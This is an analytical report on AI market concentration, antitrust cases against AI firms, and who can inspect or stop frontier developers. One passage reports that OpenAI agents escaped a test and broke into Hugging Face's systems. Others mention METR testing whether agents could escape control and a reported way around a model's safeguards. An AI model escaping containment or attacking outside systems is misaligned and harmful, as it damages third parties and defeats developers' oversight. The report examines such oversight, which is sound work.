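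However, a country doesn't have to use its own model every day, or match the frontier, to gain bargaining power. Suppose a foreign service is worth €100 million a year to a country with no substitute. The country loses all of that if the supplier leaves, so it might accept almost any demand that costs less. Now suppose it has a substitute worth €70 million a year and would spend €10 million on switching. Losing the foreign service for a year would cost it

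100 − (70 − 10) = €40 million.

The substitute is clearly worse, but it removes 60% of the supplier's leverage. If the chance of a year-long cut-off is 5% a year, the substitute also saves an average of €3 million a year. That saving could justify keeping an open-weight system in reserve, but not building a frontier model. To justify spending much more, a government has to show that its stronger bargaining position gets it better prices or terms, or that the project has other benefits, such as better service in its own language.

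The ICC has already adopted a fallback by replacing Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German product. Estonia could prepare one for its schools by testing an open-weight model against its 19 criteria. The Tartu experts warn that a domestic version might be less secure as well as less capable, so it would be better to test for this before an emergency. Schools would also need to practise switching, because a backup would be of little use in the middle of a term if teachers had never used it.

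Having two American suppliers protects a customer from one company's price rise or technical failure, but much less from a decision by the US government. When the EU could not get Mythos, it had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which helped with the immediate problem. However, the US government had also slowed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

The United States could not cut off a country's access to a Chinese open-weight model once the country had downloaded it, but the country would have to check the model for security flaws and political bias. Apertus avoids some of those worries, though it performs worse. Both need chips that the United States can restrict, although an export ban usually works slowly because it stops a country from buying new chips and leaves the old ones running. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, lost its best models within hours.

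## What can competition law do about it?

Competition authorities can block a merger, stop a dominant firm from abusing its position, or strike down an agreement between rivals. They can't act against a firm merely for being large. Courts and authorities have ordered Google and Meta to change practices that could shut out rival chatbots. They have done much less about the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers.

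### What an authority has to prove

| Tool | Main laws | What the authority or plaintiff must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Merger control | Clayton Act, section 7 (US); Merger Regulation (EU); Enterprise Act 2002 (UK) | One company has acquired shares, assets or control of another, and the deal is likely to reduce competition substantially |
| Abuse of dominance | Sherman Act, section 2 (US); Article 102 (EU) | A firm dominates a defined market and has used improper means to keep or exploit that position |
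| Agreements between rivals | Sherman Act, section 1 (US); Article 101 (EU) | The firms agreed on something, and the agreement restricts competition unreasonably |

Dominance cases often depend on how a court defines the market. European courts generally presume that a firm is dominant if it has held at least half of a market for some time. Anthropic probably had about half of frontier developers' revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but it had only recently overtaken OpenAI. Measures of ChatGPT's share of chatbot use range from 45% to 81%. Even a clearly dominant firm does not break the law by winning customers with a better product.

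### Why the cloud partnerships escaped merger review

A cloud company can get much of what it would want from a takeover by combining a minority stake with supply contracts. American companies also don't have to notify the government before they buy non-voting shares, the kind Amazon and Google reportedly hold in Anthropic.

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American competition agencies, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to disclose the terms of their partnerships. FTC staff reported in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) that the developers had to spend a large part of the cloud companies' investment on those companies' own cloud services. The cloud companies received shares of revenue and, to varying degrees, exclusive rights and a say in the developers' decisions. They could also see information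 that competitors normally keep secret, such as the developers' finances and customer usage, even though all three make their own models. At least some of the companies had considered a cloud company buying its partner outright.

FTC staff warned in a study that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers, and harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to switch cloud providers. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. The title of *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) indicates that Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, supported only part of the study.

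Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a company's control over another even when it falls short of a takeover. British law recognises three levels of control: material influence over a company's policy, control of that policy in practice, and full legal control. The CMA can investigate when a company acquires one of these or moves up to the next. It began looking at Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI in December 2023, after OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman and then reinstated him within days, possibly with Microsoft's help.

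In March 2025 the CMA decided that it had no power to review the partnership. *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) explains that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI was not selling anything in Britain and the CMA saw no reason to investigate. By the time OpenAI became important, the deadline for reviewing that step had passed. The CMA could therefore act only if Microsoft had since gained actual control. It concluded that Microsoft had not, particularly because OpenAI had become less reliant on Microsoft's computing power. The CMA added that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

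An authority that acts early has little evidence of harm, but it may miss its deadline if it waits. Companies can also change their terms during an investigation. Microsoft gave up part of its exclusivity in January 2025, two months before the CMA's decision. Whatever the reason, that helped competition, but it also made a finding of control less likely. Microsoft's later stake of about 27% would reopen the question only if it gave Microsoft a higher level of control.

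### Hiring the team and leaving the company

In 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff and licensed the start-up's technology, but the company continued to exist. Deals like this often fall outside the notification rules because the buyer acquires no voting shares or productive assets, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). The CMA still treated the hiring as a merger, but cleared it. The European Commission, the EU's competition authority, also looked at the deal but made no decision because of the rules on its jurisdiction.

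Ferguson confirmed in January 2026 that the FTC was examining whether companies structure such deals to avoid notification. The Commission's draft merger guidelines, published in April, would let it look more closely at hires that may eliminate a young competitor. Early notification matters more here than in an ordinary merger because a court can order a company to sell a subsidiary but can't order researchers to return to their old employer. By then, the start-up may also have nothing left to compete with.

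### Google's search remedies and Gemini

In August 2024 federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, partly by paying Apple and other companies to make Google their default search engine. A year later Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but barred exclusive distribution deals for Search, Chrome and the Gemini app. Google can still pay for default placement, though Mehta limited these contracts to one year. Google must also share some of its search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies.

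The shared data could help a chatbot answer questions about current events. OpenAI's head of ChatGPT had testified that Google refused a request for access to its search results. The limits on distribution deals should make it harder for Google to win phone users for Gemini the way it won them for search. But Google can still put Gemini into Gmail and its search pages, where it already has billions of users.

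In May 2026, Mehta declined to suspend part of the judgment while Google appeals. Both Google's appeal and the government's were still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

### Rival chatbots in WhatsApp

Meta announced in October 2025 that it would bar general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT from WhatsApp's service for businesses, which would have left Meta AI as the only general assistant there. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta in December to suspend the ban while it investigated. Meta later offered rivals access for a fee, and the European Commission threatened in April 2026 to make Meta restore free access.

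On June 9 the European Commission ordered Meta to give rival AI chatbots free access to WhatsApp within five working days. This was the Commission's first use of such an emergency power since 2019, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first. Meta said it would appeal. It faces fines of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it doesn't comply, ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026) reported.

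Meta complained that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large companies use for free a service that many European businesses pay for. Meta has a point about who benefits, since ChatGPT is already the most popular chatbot. But the order also covers small developers, which need WhatsApp's users more than OpenAI does. The Commission published its full reasoning in October. It rejected Meta's arguments that technical pressures justified the ban and that the fees restored real access, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

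The emergency order against Meta shows that competition authorities can act faster than they did in the Google search case, where remedies came almost five years after the lawsuit. An emergency order is faster because it requires only initial evidence of a violation and a risk of serious, irreparable harm. The Commission could still find that Meta broke no law.

### xAI's suit and other cases

In August 2025 xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas over their deal to put ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system. According to IBTimes' *Musk's XAI Sues Apple, OpenAI Alleging Antitrust Violations*, xAI claims that Apple has 65% of the American smartphone market and that OpenAI has at least 80% of the chatbot market. xAI also accuses Apple of favouring ChatGPT in its App Store rankings. OpenAI called the suit part of a pattern of harassment by Elon Musk.

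A judge let xAI's case go ahead in the autumn of 2025. xAI would have to persuade a court that chatbots are a separate market, and that Apple's choice of ChatGPT was more than an ordinary decision about its own product. Apple announced in January 2026 that Google's Gemini would power a new version of Siri, which makes it harder to argue that OpenAI has shut rivals out of the iPhone. xAI could still seek damages for the earlier period.

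Google faces several other inquiries over AI. In December 2025 the Commission began investigating whether Google unfairly uses publishers' articles and YouTube videos for its AI products. In January 2026 it opened proceedings under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on very large platforms, to specify how Google must share search data and open Android to competing AI services. In Britain, the CMA gained the power in October 2025 to set special rules for Google's search business. That power covers the AI answers on Google's search pages but did not at first cover the Gemini app.

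Authorities in Asia began with studies. South Korea's published one on generative AI in December 2024, and India's published one in October 2025. In December 2025, Japan's began examining how AI search services use news articles. A California law against monopolisation by a single company will take effect in 2027, creating another way to bring cases to court.

### Can competitors agree to slow down?

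On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the development of their most capable models until safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed support the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

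The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. The plaintiffs don't object to each company deciding for itself to slow down, only to a collective decision, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. But the employees' statement explains why someone worried about safety might want a collective decision, since a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a less careful competitor.

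American courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal without weighing their benefits. Price-fixing is the best-known example, but agreements to limit output can also qualify. For other agreements, courts weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could see an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output, in which case a safety justification would probably not make it legal.

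A 1978 Supreme Court case is especially awkward for the AI companies. The National Society of Professional Engineers had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so companies could not justify a restriction by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. Supporters of an AI slowdown make a similar argument, though the engineers' rule was about prices and the AI companies want to discuss how they develop their products.

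The subscribers still have a difficult case. Four executives endorsing an idea in public is weak evidence that their companies made an agreement, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2. The subscribers also have to prove that they lost something. In a case this year, a judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google's default deals had held back innovation in search, because the consumers had no evidence that they would otherwise have had better search engines. The ChatGPT subscribers could have the same difficulty proving what OpenAI would have sold them if it had moved faster.

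### Low-risk and high-risk cooperation

Competition law can allow much of the joint work that safety researchers want. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that the same approach could cover reports of weaknesses in models, but not agreements on how fast to develop them. The antitrust risk increases as companies move from discussing a technical danger to discussing what each will build and when it will sell it.

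| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One company lets outside evaluators inspect its models | Very low | It makes no agreement with a competitor |
| Sharing reports of attacks, misuse or weaknesses in models | Low | Companies need not reveal prices or plans |
| Joint safety research or testing | Low to moderate | Each company can still decide what to release |
| Common safety standards | Moderate | Large companies could write rules that small ones can't afford to meet |
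| Sharing release dates or training budgets | High | Competitors could use the information to coordinate |
| Agreed limits on computing power, training or release dates | Very high | A court could see them as limits on output |

Amodei's proposal includes items from both ends of this table. Anthropic has already promised to admit outside evaluators without waiting for other companies. But Amodei also wants developers in democratic countries to agree on checkpoints, which are tests that a model with a dangerous ability would have to pass before they developed or released it further. Competitors who agreed on such a checkpoint privately would take a considerable legal risk, but they wouldn't need an agreement if a government imposed the same checkpoint by law.

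### A waiver or official guidance?

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety rules but that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to start work. President Trump rejected calls for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a much broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

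Ferguson suspects that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption want to keep out competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* by Hanley and Rao (2026) calls the exemption request a ruse. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, sees no need for an exemption because the law already permits genuine safety work. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern.

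In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the competition agencies would help. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another, citing the engineers' case, doubted that agencies could lawfully weigh safety against lost competition. At least one was open to an exemption. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name the experts or say how many held each view, so the paper is better evidence of the arguments than of how widely antitrust lawyers share them.

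Developers do seem to need guidance. Employees of leading developers often say their companies' lawyers discourage cooperation because of antitrust risk, according to Just Security. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration at the end of the Biden administration. In February 2026 they asked for comments on possible new guidance, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, suggested in comments quoted by the think tank CEI that the guidance describe safe forms of collaboration and exclude agreements on prices or output.

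But official guidance can't stop a private lawsuit. Courts may find it persuasive, yet customers who win an American antitrust case can still collect three times their losses. Guidance should be enough for companies that want to share reports of attacks or test models together. If they want to agree on limits to development, they probably need an act of Congress, and Congress could then set the limits itself.

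### Which remedies would help?

Limits on exclusive deals look like the most practical remedy. A judge has already imposed them on Google, and a competition authority could also limit contracts that stop a developer from using other clouds or stop an investor from backing the developer's competitors. OpenAI negotiated its way out of Microsoft's exclusive rights, so the largest developers may not need this help. A start-up with less bargaining power would gain more, although some investors might offer it less money without exclusivity.

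Separating cloud companies from model developers would go much further. Google would have to split Gemini from its cloud business, while Amazon and Microsoft would have to give up their own models and perhaps their stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI. Cloud companies would then have less reason to favour their own models or misuse what they learn about customers. But the break-up would weaken Google, the most likely third leader in frontier AI, and could cut off the kind of investment that helped Anthropic catch up with OpenAI. American judges have been reluctant to order break-ups. Mehta let Google keep Chrome, and in September 2026 another judge let it keep its advertising exchange.

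A milder alternative would require cloud companies to offer computing power to all developers on equal terms. The dispute over WhatsApp shows how hard such a rule is to enforce, because Meta offered access at a price that the Commission considered too high for competitors. Someone would also have to set a fair price for chips and decide who gets them first when there aren't enough. Technical access can take years. Mayer Brown counts 56 formal requests to connect with one mobile platform under the Digital Markets Act, and none had produced a working solution by this spring.

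Making data portable would be cheaper. In the advertising case, the judge ordered Google to let publishers take their data elsewhere. ChatGPT users can already download their conversations, but they would benefit more if another chatbot could easily use what ChatGPT remembers about them. Portability would help businesses less, because they would still have to test their software with the new model, and it would not reduce the cost of training a model.

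### What competition law can't reach

Akimitsu argues that antitrust can't reach the most concentrated parts of the AI supply chain because they are in foreign or state hands. That is certainly true of China's export controls on gallium, which are acts of a government, but less true of the Dutch company ASML, which is subject to EU competition law. Even if the Commission found an abuse, however, fining ASML would not create a second supplier of lithography machines.

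Competition law also does little about political influence. American courts generally protect companies that jointly lobby the government, even when the law they want would hurt their competitors. The subscribers suing over the slowdown accept that AI companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. A few rich developers can therefore shape the rules for everyone else without violating antitrust law. Campaign-finance and lobbying laws would have to limit this influence.

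An AI company can also be dangerous without abusing its market position. It might release a model that helps criminals attack hospitals, or gain influence by keeping its most capable model for its own use. Competition authorities usually can't force a company to sell a product it has never offered, and they have no general power to stop it from using that product itself. Splitting the company up wouldn't necessarily help either, since each successor could have a copy of the dangerous model.

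## Who can inspect or overrule the leading AI companies?

Many people outside the leading AI companies can ask questions about their models, and some can test them, but very few can stop them. The main exception is the US government, which blocked or delayed several models in 2026, mostly without telling the public.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, offer a test for telling real control from the appearance of it. They define control of an AI system as being able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it and stop the system in time to make a difference, and having to answer for failing to act. The power to warn, audit or publish a report isn't enough. They also ask for evidence: the name of whoever decides, the date the arrangement began, a number that someone else can check, and a way to stop the system that somebody has used or tested.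 As of October 2026, they knew of no leading developer that had said who outside the company could stop anything.

### Owners and boards

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, can appoint and remove the company's directors. This right doesn't depend on the size of its stake. New investors have diluted that stake from 26% to about 23%, if it shrank at the same rate as Microsoft's.

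The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, and the company accepted conditions in return for their agreement. OpenAI must also notify them before it makes major changes to its governance. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can order the company to hold back a model, even one that meets the company's own risk limits. On safety questions, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

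On paper, the committee's power to halt work is among the strongest at any developer. But when the conditions took effect, almost all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. OpenAI's directors also know that overruling management can set off a staff revolt, because nearly all employees threatened to leave for Microsoft during Sam Altman's brief dismissal in 2023.

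OpenAI itself stopped one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests in September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). This is good evidence that OpenAI can hold back a model at some disadvantage to itself, but it doesn't show that anyone else can make it do so.

At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's shares, elects a majority of the board and could therefore replace directors who ignored a danger. The seven founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, Fortune reported in October 2026. They lose that control if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the share. The trust has not overruled Anthropic's managers in any publicly known case, and its powers can be amended.

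People who bought Anthropic's shares in November have almost no say in how the company is run, but the flotation made it easier to inspect. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic now has to publish audited accounts and a list of its main risks.

Founders have even more control at Meta and SpaceX. Mark Zuckerberg owns about an eighth of Meta but has roughly 60% of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. Elon Musk also holds a majority of the votes at SpaceX. Google's two founders together have just over half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Zuckerberg or Musk could order a dangerous model stopped, but either could also replace board members who disagreed with him.

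### Laws and bills

The strongest law in force is the EU's AI Act. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document how they build them. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model, it must also test the model for large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand access to a model and order the developer to withdraw it from the EU. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $1 billion for Anthropic. These powers are four months old, so there is little evidence of how well they work.

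Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which few other officials have any right to see. But the law doesn't let the state block a model. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter.

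New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has gone further by requiring safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and California has passed laws to check the auditors.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

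| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | What officials can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; enforcement since August 2026 | Technical documents, incident reports and, on demand, the model | Sale or use in the EU |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Safety plans, incident reports, summaries of internal risks | Nothing directly; they can seek fines |
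| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Safety plans and incident reports | Nothing directly; they can seek fines |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Reviews by independent organisations | Dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Reviews by independent organisations | Any release they have not approved |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Models, through government evaluators inside the companies | Releases, and overly rapid growth in capabilities |

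The SAFE AI Act would reach furthest into the companies. Government evaluators would test models before developers used them internally and before release, and officials could require a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that officials could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the rules would start only after 18 months, which is longer than OpenAI took to go from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2.

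None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. That is a large change since the summer, when the earlier version of the FRONTIER Act would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The change may lose the bills votes. They have one Republican backer between them, who supports the SAFE AI Act.

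### The White House's public pledge and private vetoes

In public, the Trump administration has mostly left safety to the companies. On September 29, 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised controls on their models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to receive the reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). An executive order issued the same day renamed AI but gave officials no new power over models.

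Nobody can enforce the accord in court. It includes no government-appointed auditor or common way of testing models, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so a company could hire a lenient auditor and still keep its promise. Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework", though he thought this better than each company grading only its own. The SI Force, a group of senior officials that President Trump set up in October, has since given developers until December 31 to hire their auditors.

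Officials have been much stricter in private. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the process to a secret regulatory regime.

Two government interventions became public in June. In the first, an export order made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for almost three weeks. Officials acted after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. It may well have been right to report the problem, but a regulator that learns about a model from the developer's competitor needs a way to check the information.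 In the second, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed but objected to making this the normal procedure.

The administration meets the hardest part of the Rosenbacke test because it has stopped models. The NSA also has the staff to test them, which most regulators lack. But officials have not said who makes these decisions, how many models they have rejected or what standard they apply. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House sent its draft safety standards to the developers in July but did not publish them. The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over military uses of Claude. The public would have no way of finding out if the administration held back a model to punish a company or approved a dangerous one to reward a friend.

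### Testers and supervisors

Outside evaluators have more access to the models than most officials do, but only when the developers grant it. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested Anthropic's Mythos and many other models, but it can't require a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. METR, a Californian non-profit, tests how well AI agents carry out long tasks and whether they could escape human control. To get the information it needed for its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR had to let OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff approve the text.

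Testing a model shortly before release can also miss what happens earlier. In July 2026 the AI software company Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own agents had done it after escaping from a test. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers had seen some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until July. An outsider who visited for a week before a product launch would have had little chance of seeing that traffic.

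Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and OpenAI has made the same commitment. Anthropic modeled the arrangement on bank supervisors who work inside banks. But Rosenbacke and colleagues object that a bank doesn't choose or directly pay its supervisor. They add that the supervisor can move from questions to warnings to orders, and finally freeze the bank's activities. They propose paying evaluators from a shared fund and giving them the power to halt certain steps, such as very large training runs.

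A company that accepted such a stop alone could fall behind competitors. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore first ask companies only to publish who holds each power and how long a model took to build compared with how long independent experts took to check it. These measures would make weak oversight easier to spot, but a company could publish this information and still release the model. Legal powers also guarantee little if nobody uses them. Switzerland's bank supervisor had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

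### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can notice dangers long before outsiders do, but their employer can fire them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

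The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. An outsider would need to see the messages and the policy to judge. OpenAI has good reasons to protect some secrets, including from spies, but it investigated the case, interpreted its own policy and chose the penalty, so its account is not independent evidence.

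California's new law, SB 53, would help only some employees in this position. It protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to state or federal authorities, or to managers who can act on it. It doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR as recipients of protected reports. A researcher who wants protection may therefore have to go to the attorney general, which is a much bigger step than talking to the people who test the model.

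### Voters and data centres

Local communities can block the data centres that AI companies badly need. In November 2026, Americans voted against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI kicks off charm offensive to change voters' view of data centres*. Democrats who had promised to pause new permits and tighten construction rules also won governorships from Republicans in Texas, Georgia and Ohio. Local opposition had already disrupted at least 45 projects worth $68 billion between April and June, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI announces changes to how it handles data centres*.

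Two days after the election, OpenAI published promises that it said it had been preparing for months. It promised to stop using non-disclosure agreements with public officials when negotiating over sites, though it would still protect proprietary information. It also promised to make sure households didn't pay for its electricity, to use less power during peak demand, and to publish data on noise, water and energy. OpenAI wants these promises to become law for other companies too.

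Residents would learn much more about a project under these terms, and ending the secrecy agreements amounts to admitting that officials could not tell voters everything while they negotiated. But OpenAI rents most of its data centres, so it needs the owners' cooperation to keep several of the promises. Until legislators act, residents also have no obvious way to enforce them.

A town can block a data centre over its noise or water use, but its residents can do so without learning anything about the model that would run there, and the developer can look for another site. If enough states refused data centres, AI companies would have less computing power and might have to slow down, but they could also move more of the work to places like Abu Dhabi, where residents have no vote on it.

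### The cryptography case

On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), both companies made the discoveries while testing unreleased models. Most of what the public knows about the case comes from the companies and the government agencies involved.

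The companies told the US government first. VandeHei says talks had been going on since the summer and includes Google among the companies that reported unexpectedly fast progress. The NSA feared that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the developers to pause it. It is unclear whether they all did. OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to confirm on December 5 that they were still running tests, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

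The public first heard on December 2, when the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to replace vulnerable encryption faster. The same day, it joined two other agencies in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Two days earlier, Anthropic had published unrelated research on a different kind of cryptography, which added to the confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin fell sharply and cybersecurity shares rose as investors tried to work out what the warnings meant.

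OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the government on what to disclose and when. They have not named the affected algorithms or published their methods, and they are keeping the exact dates of the discoveries secret.

There are good reasons to withhold the methods. Replacing encryption across the internet takes years, so a published attack could help criminals and hostile states long before the work was finished. Security researchers often tell the people who can fix a flaw before they tell the public. The companies also argue that testing models early gives defenders more time, and that stopping legitimate research wouldn't prevent adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. An attacker could learn where to look even from the names of the algorithms.

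Secrecy about the dates is harder to defend. A date might reveal something about how quickly the models are improving, but it would be far less useful to an attacker than a method. Without the date, outsiders can't work out how long users went without a warning. That delay matters because, as the NSA has warned, adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later (CBS News, *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*). A hospital that had known in August might have protected records that someone copied in October.

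Some of the claims have outside support. The technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). This confirmation is better evidence than the companies' word alone, but the British agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Ordinary users and independent cryptographers still can't check how serious the weaknesses are, whether the companies honoured the request to pause, or whether the two governments used the months of secrecy for their own spying. The NSA has a conflict of interest because an attack that endangers American networks could also help it read foreign messages.

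Anthropic and OpenAI probably acted responsibly by telling the government quickly. But the NSA could only ask them to pause, so the companies kept the final decision over a discovery that affects almost everyone who uses the internet. An independent panel with security clearances could review the dates and decisions now and publish its findings once the affected systems are safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a similar rule for all government AI programmes: officials may classify the content of a decision, but never the fact that a record exists.

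### Lobbying, donations and former officials

The companies also try to influence the people who write the rules. In 2025 Meta spent about $26 million lobbying the federal government, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that opposes strict state AI laws, raised about $125 million in 2025, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group supporting candidates who want stronger rules. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections.

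Brockman also gave $25 million to a political action committee supporting President Trump, and Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Both gifts were personal, and neither shows that Trump gave OpenAI anything in return. But they make it harder to trust a secret process in which Trump's officials decide whether OpenAI may release a model.

Several companies have recruited people who used to work in government. Besides George Osborne, OpenAI employs Chris Lehane, who was a lawyer and spokesman in the Clinton administration. Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in 2024, a few months after retiring as head of the NSA. Chris Liddell, who served in Trump's first White House, joined Anthropic's board in 2026. Rishi Sunak founded Britain's AI institute as prime minister and later became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic, on the condition that he did not lobby the British government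 for them.

Former officials can help AI companies in legitimate ways. Nakasone, for example, knows how to protect a company from foreign spies. But an official who hopes for a job in the industry has a reason to avoid antagonizing AI companies, and a company with a former NSA chief on its board may understand the NSA's review better than a start-up would.

### Are the companies capturing their regulators?

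Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. A few large companies gain a lot from a favourable rule and will spend heavily to get it, while each member of the public loses too little to organise against it. In AI, regulators also rely on developers for technical knowledge, and compliance costs that Google could easily afford could ruin a small competitor.

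The usual reply is that AI executives have asked for rules that would hurt their own companies. After Dario Amodei called in September for development to slow, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trump meant to dismiss the request, but his point could equally be a reason to take it seriously, since an executive who only wanted to protect profits would be unlikely to ask for limits on the company's main product.

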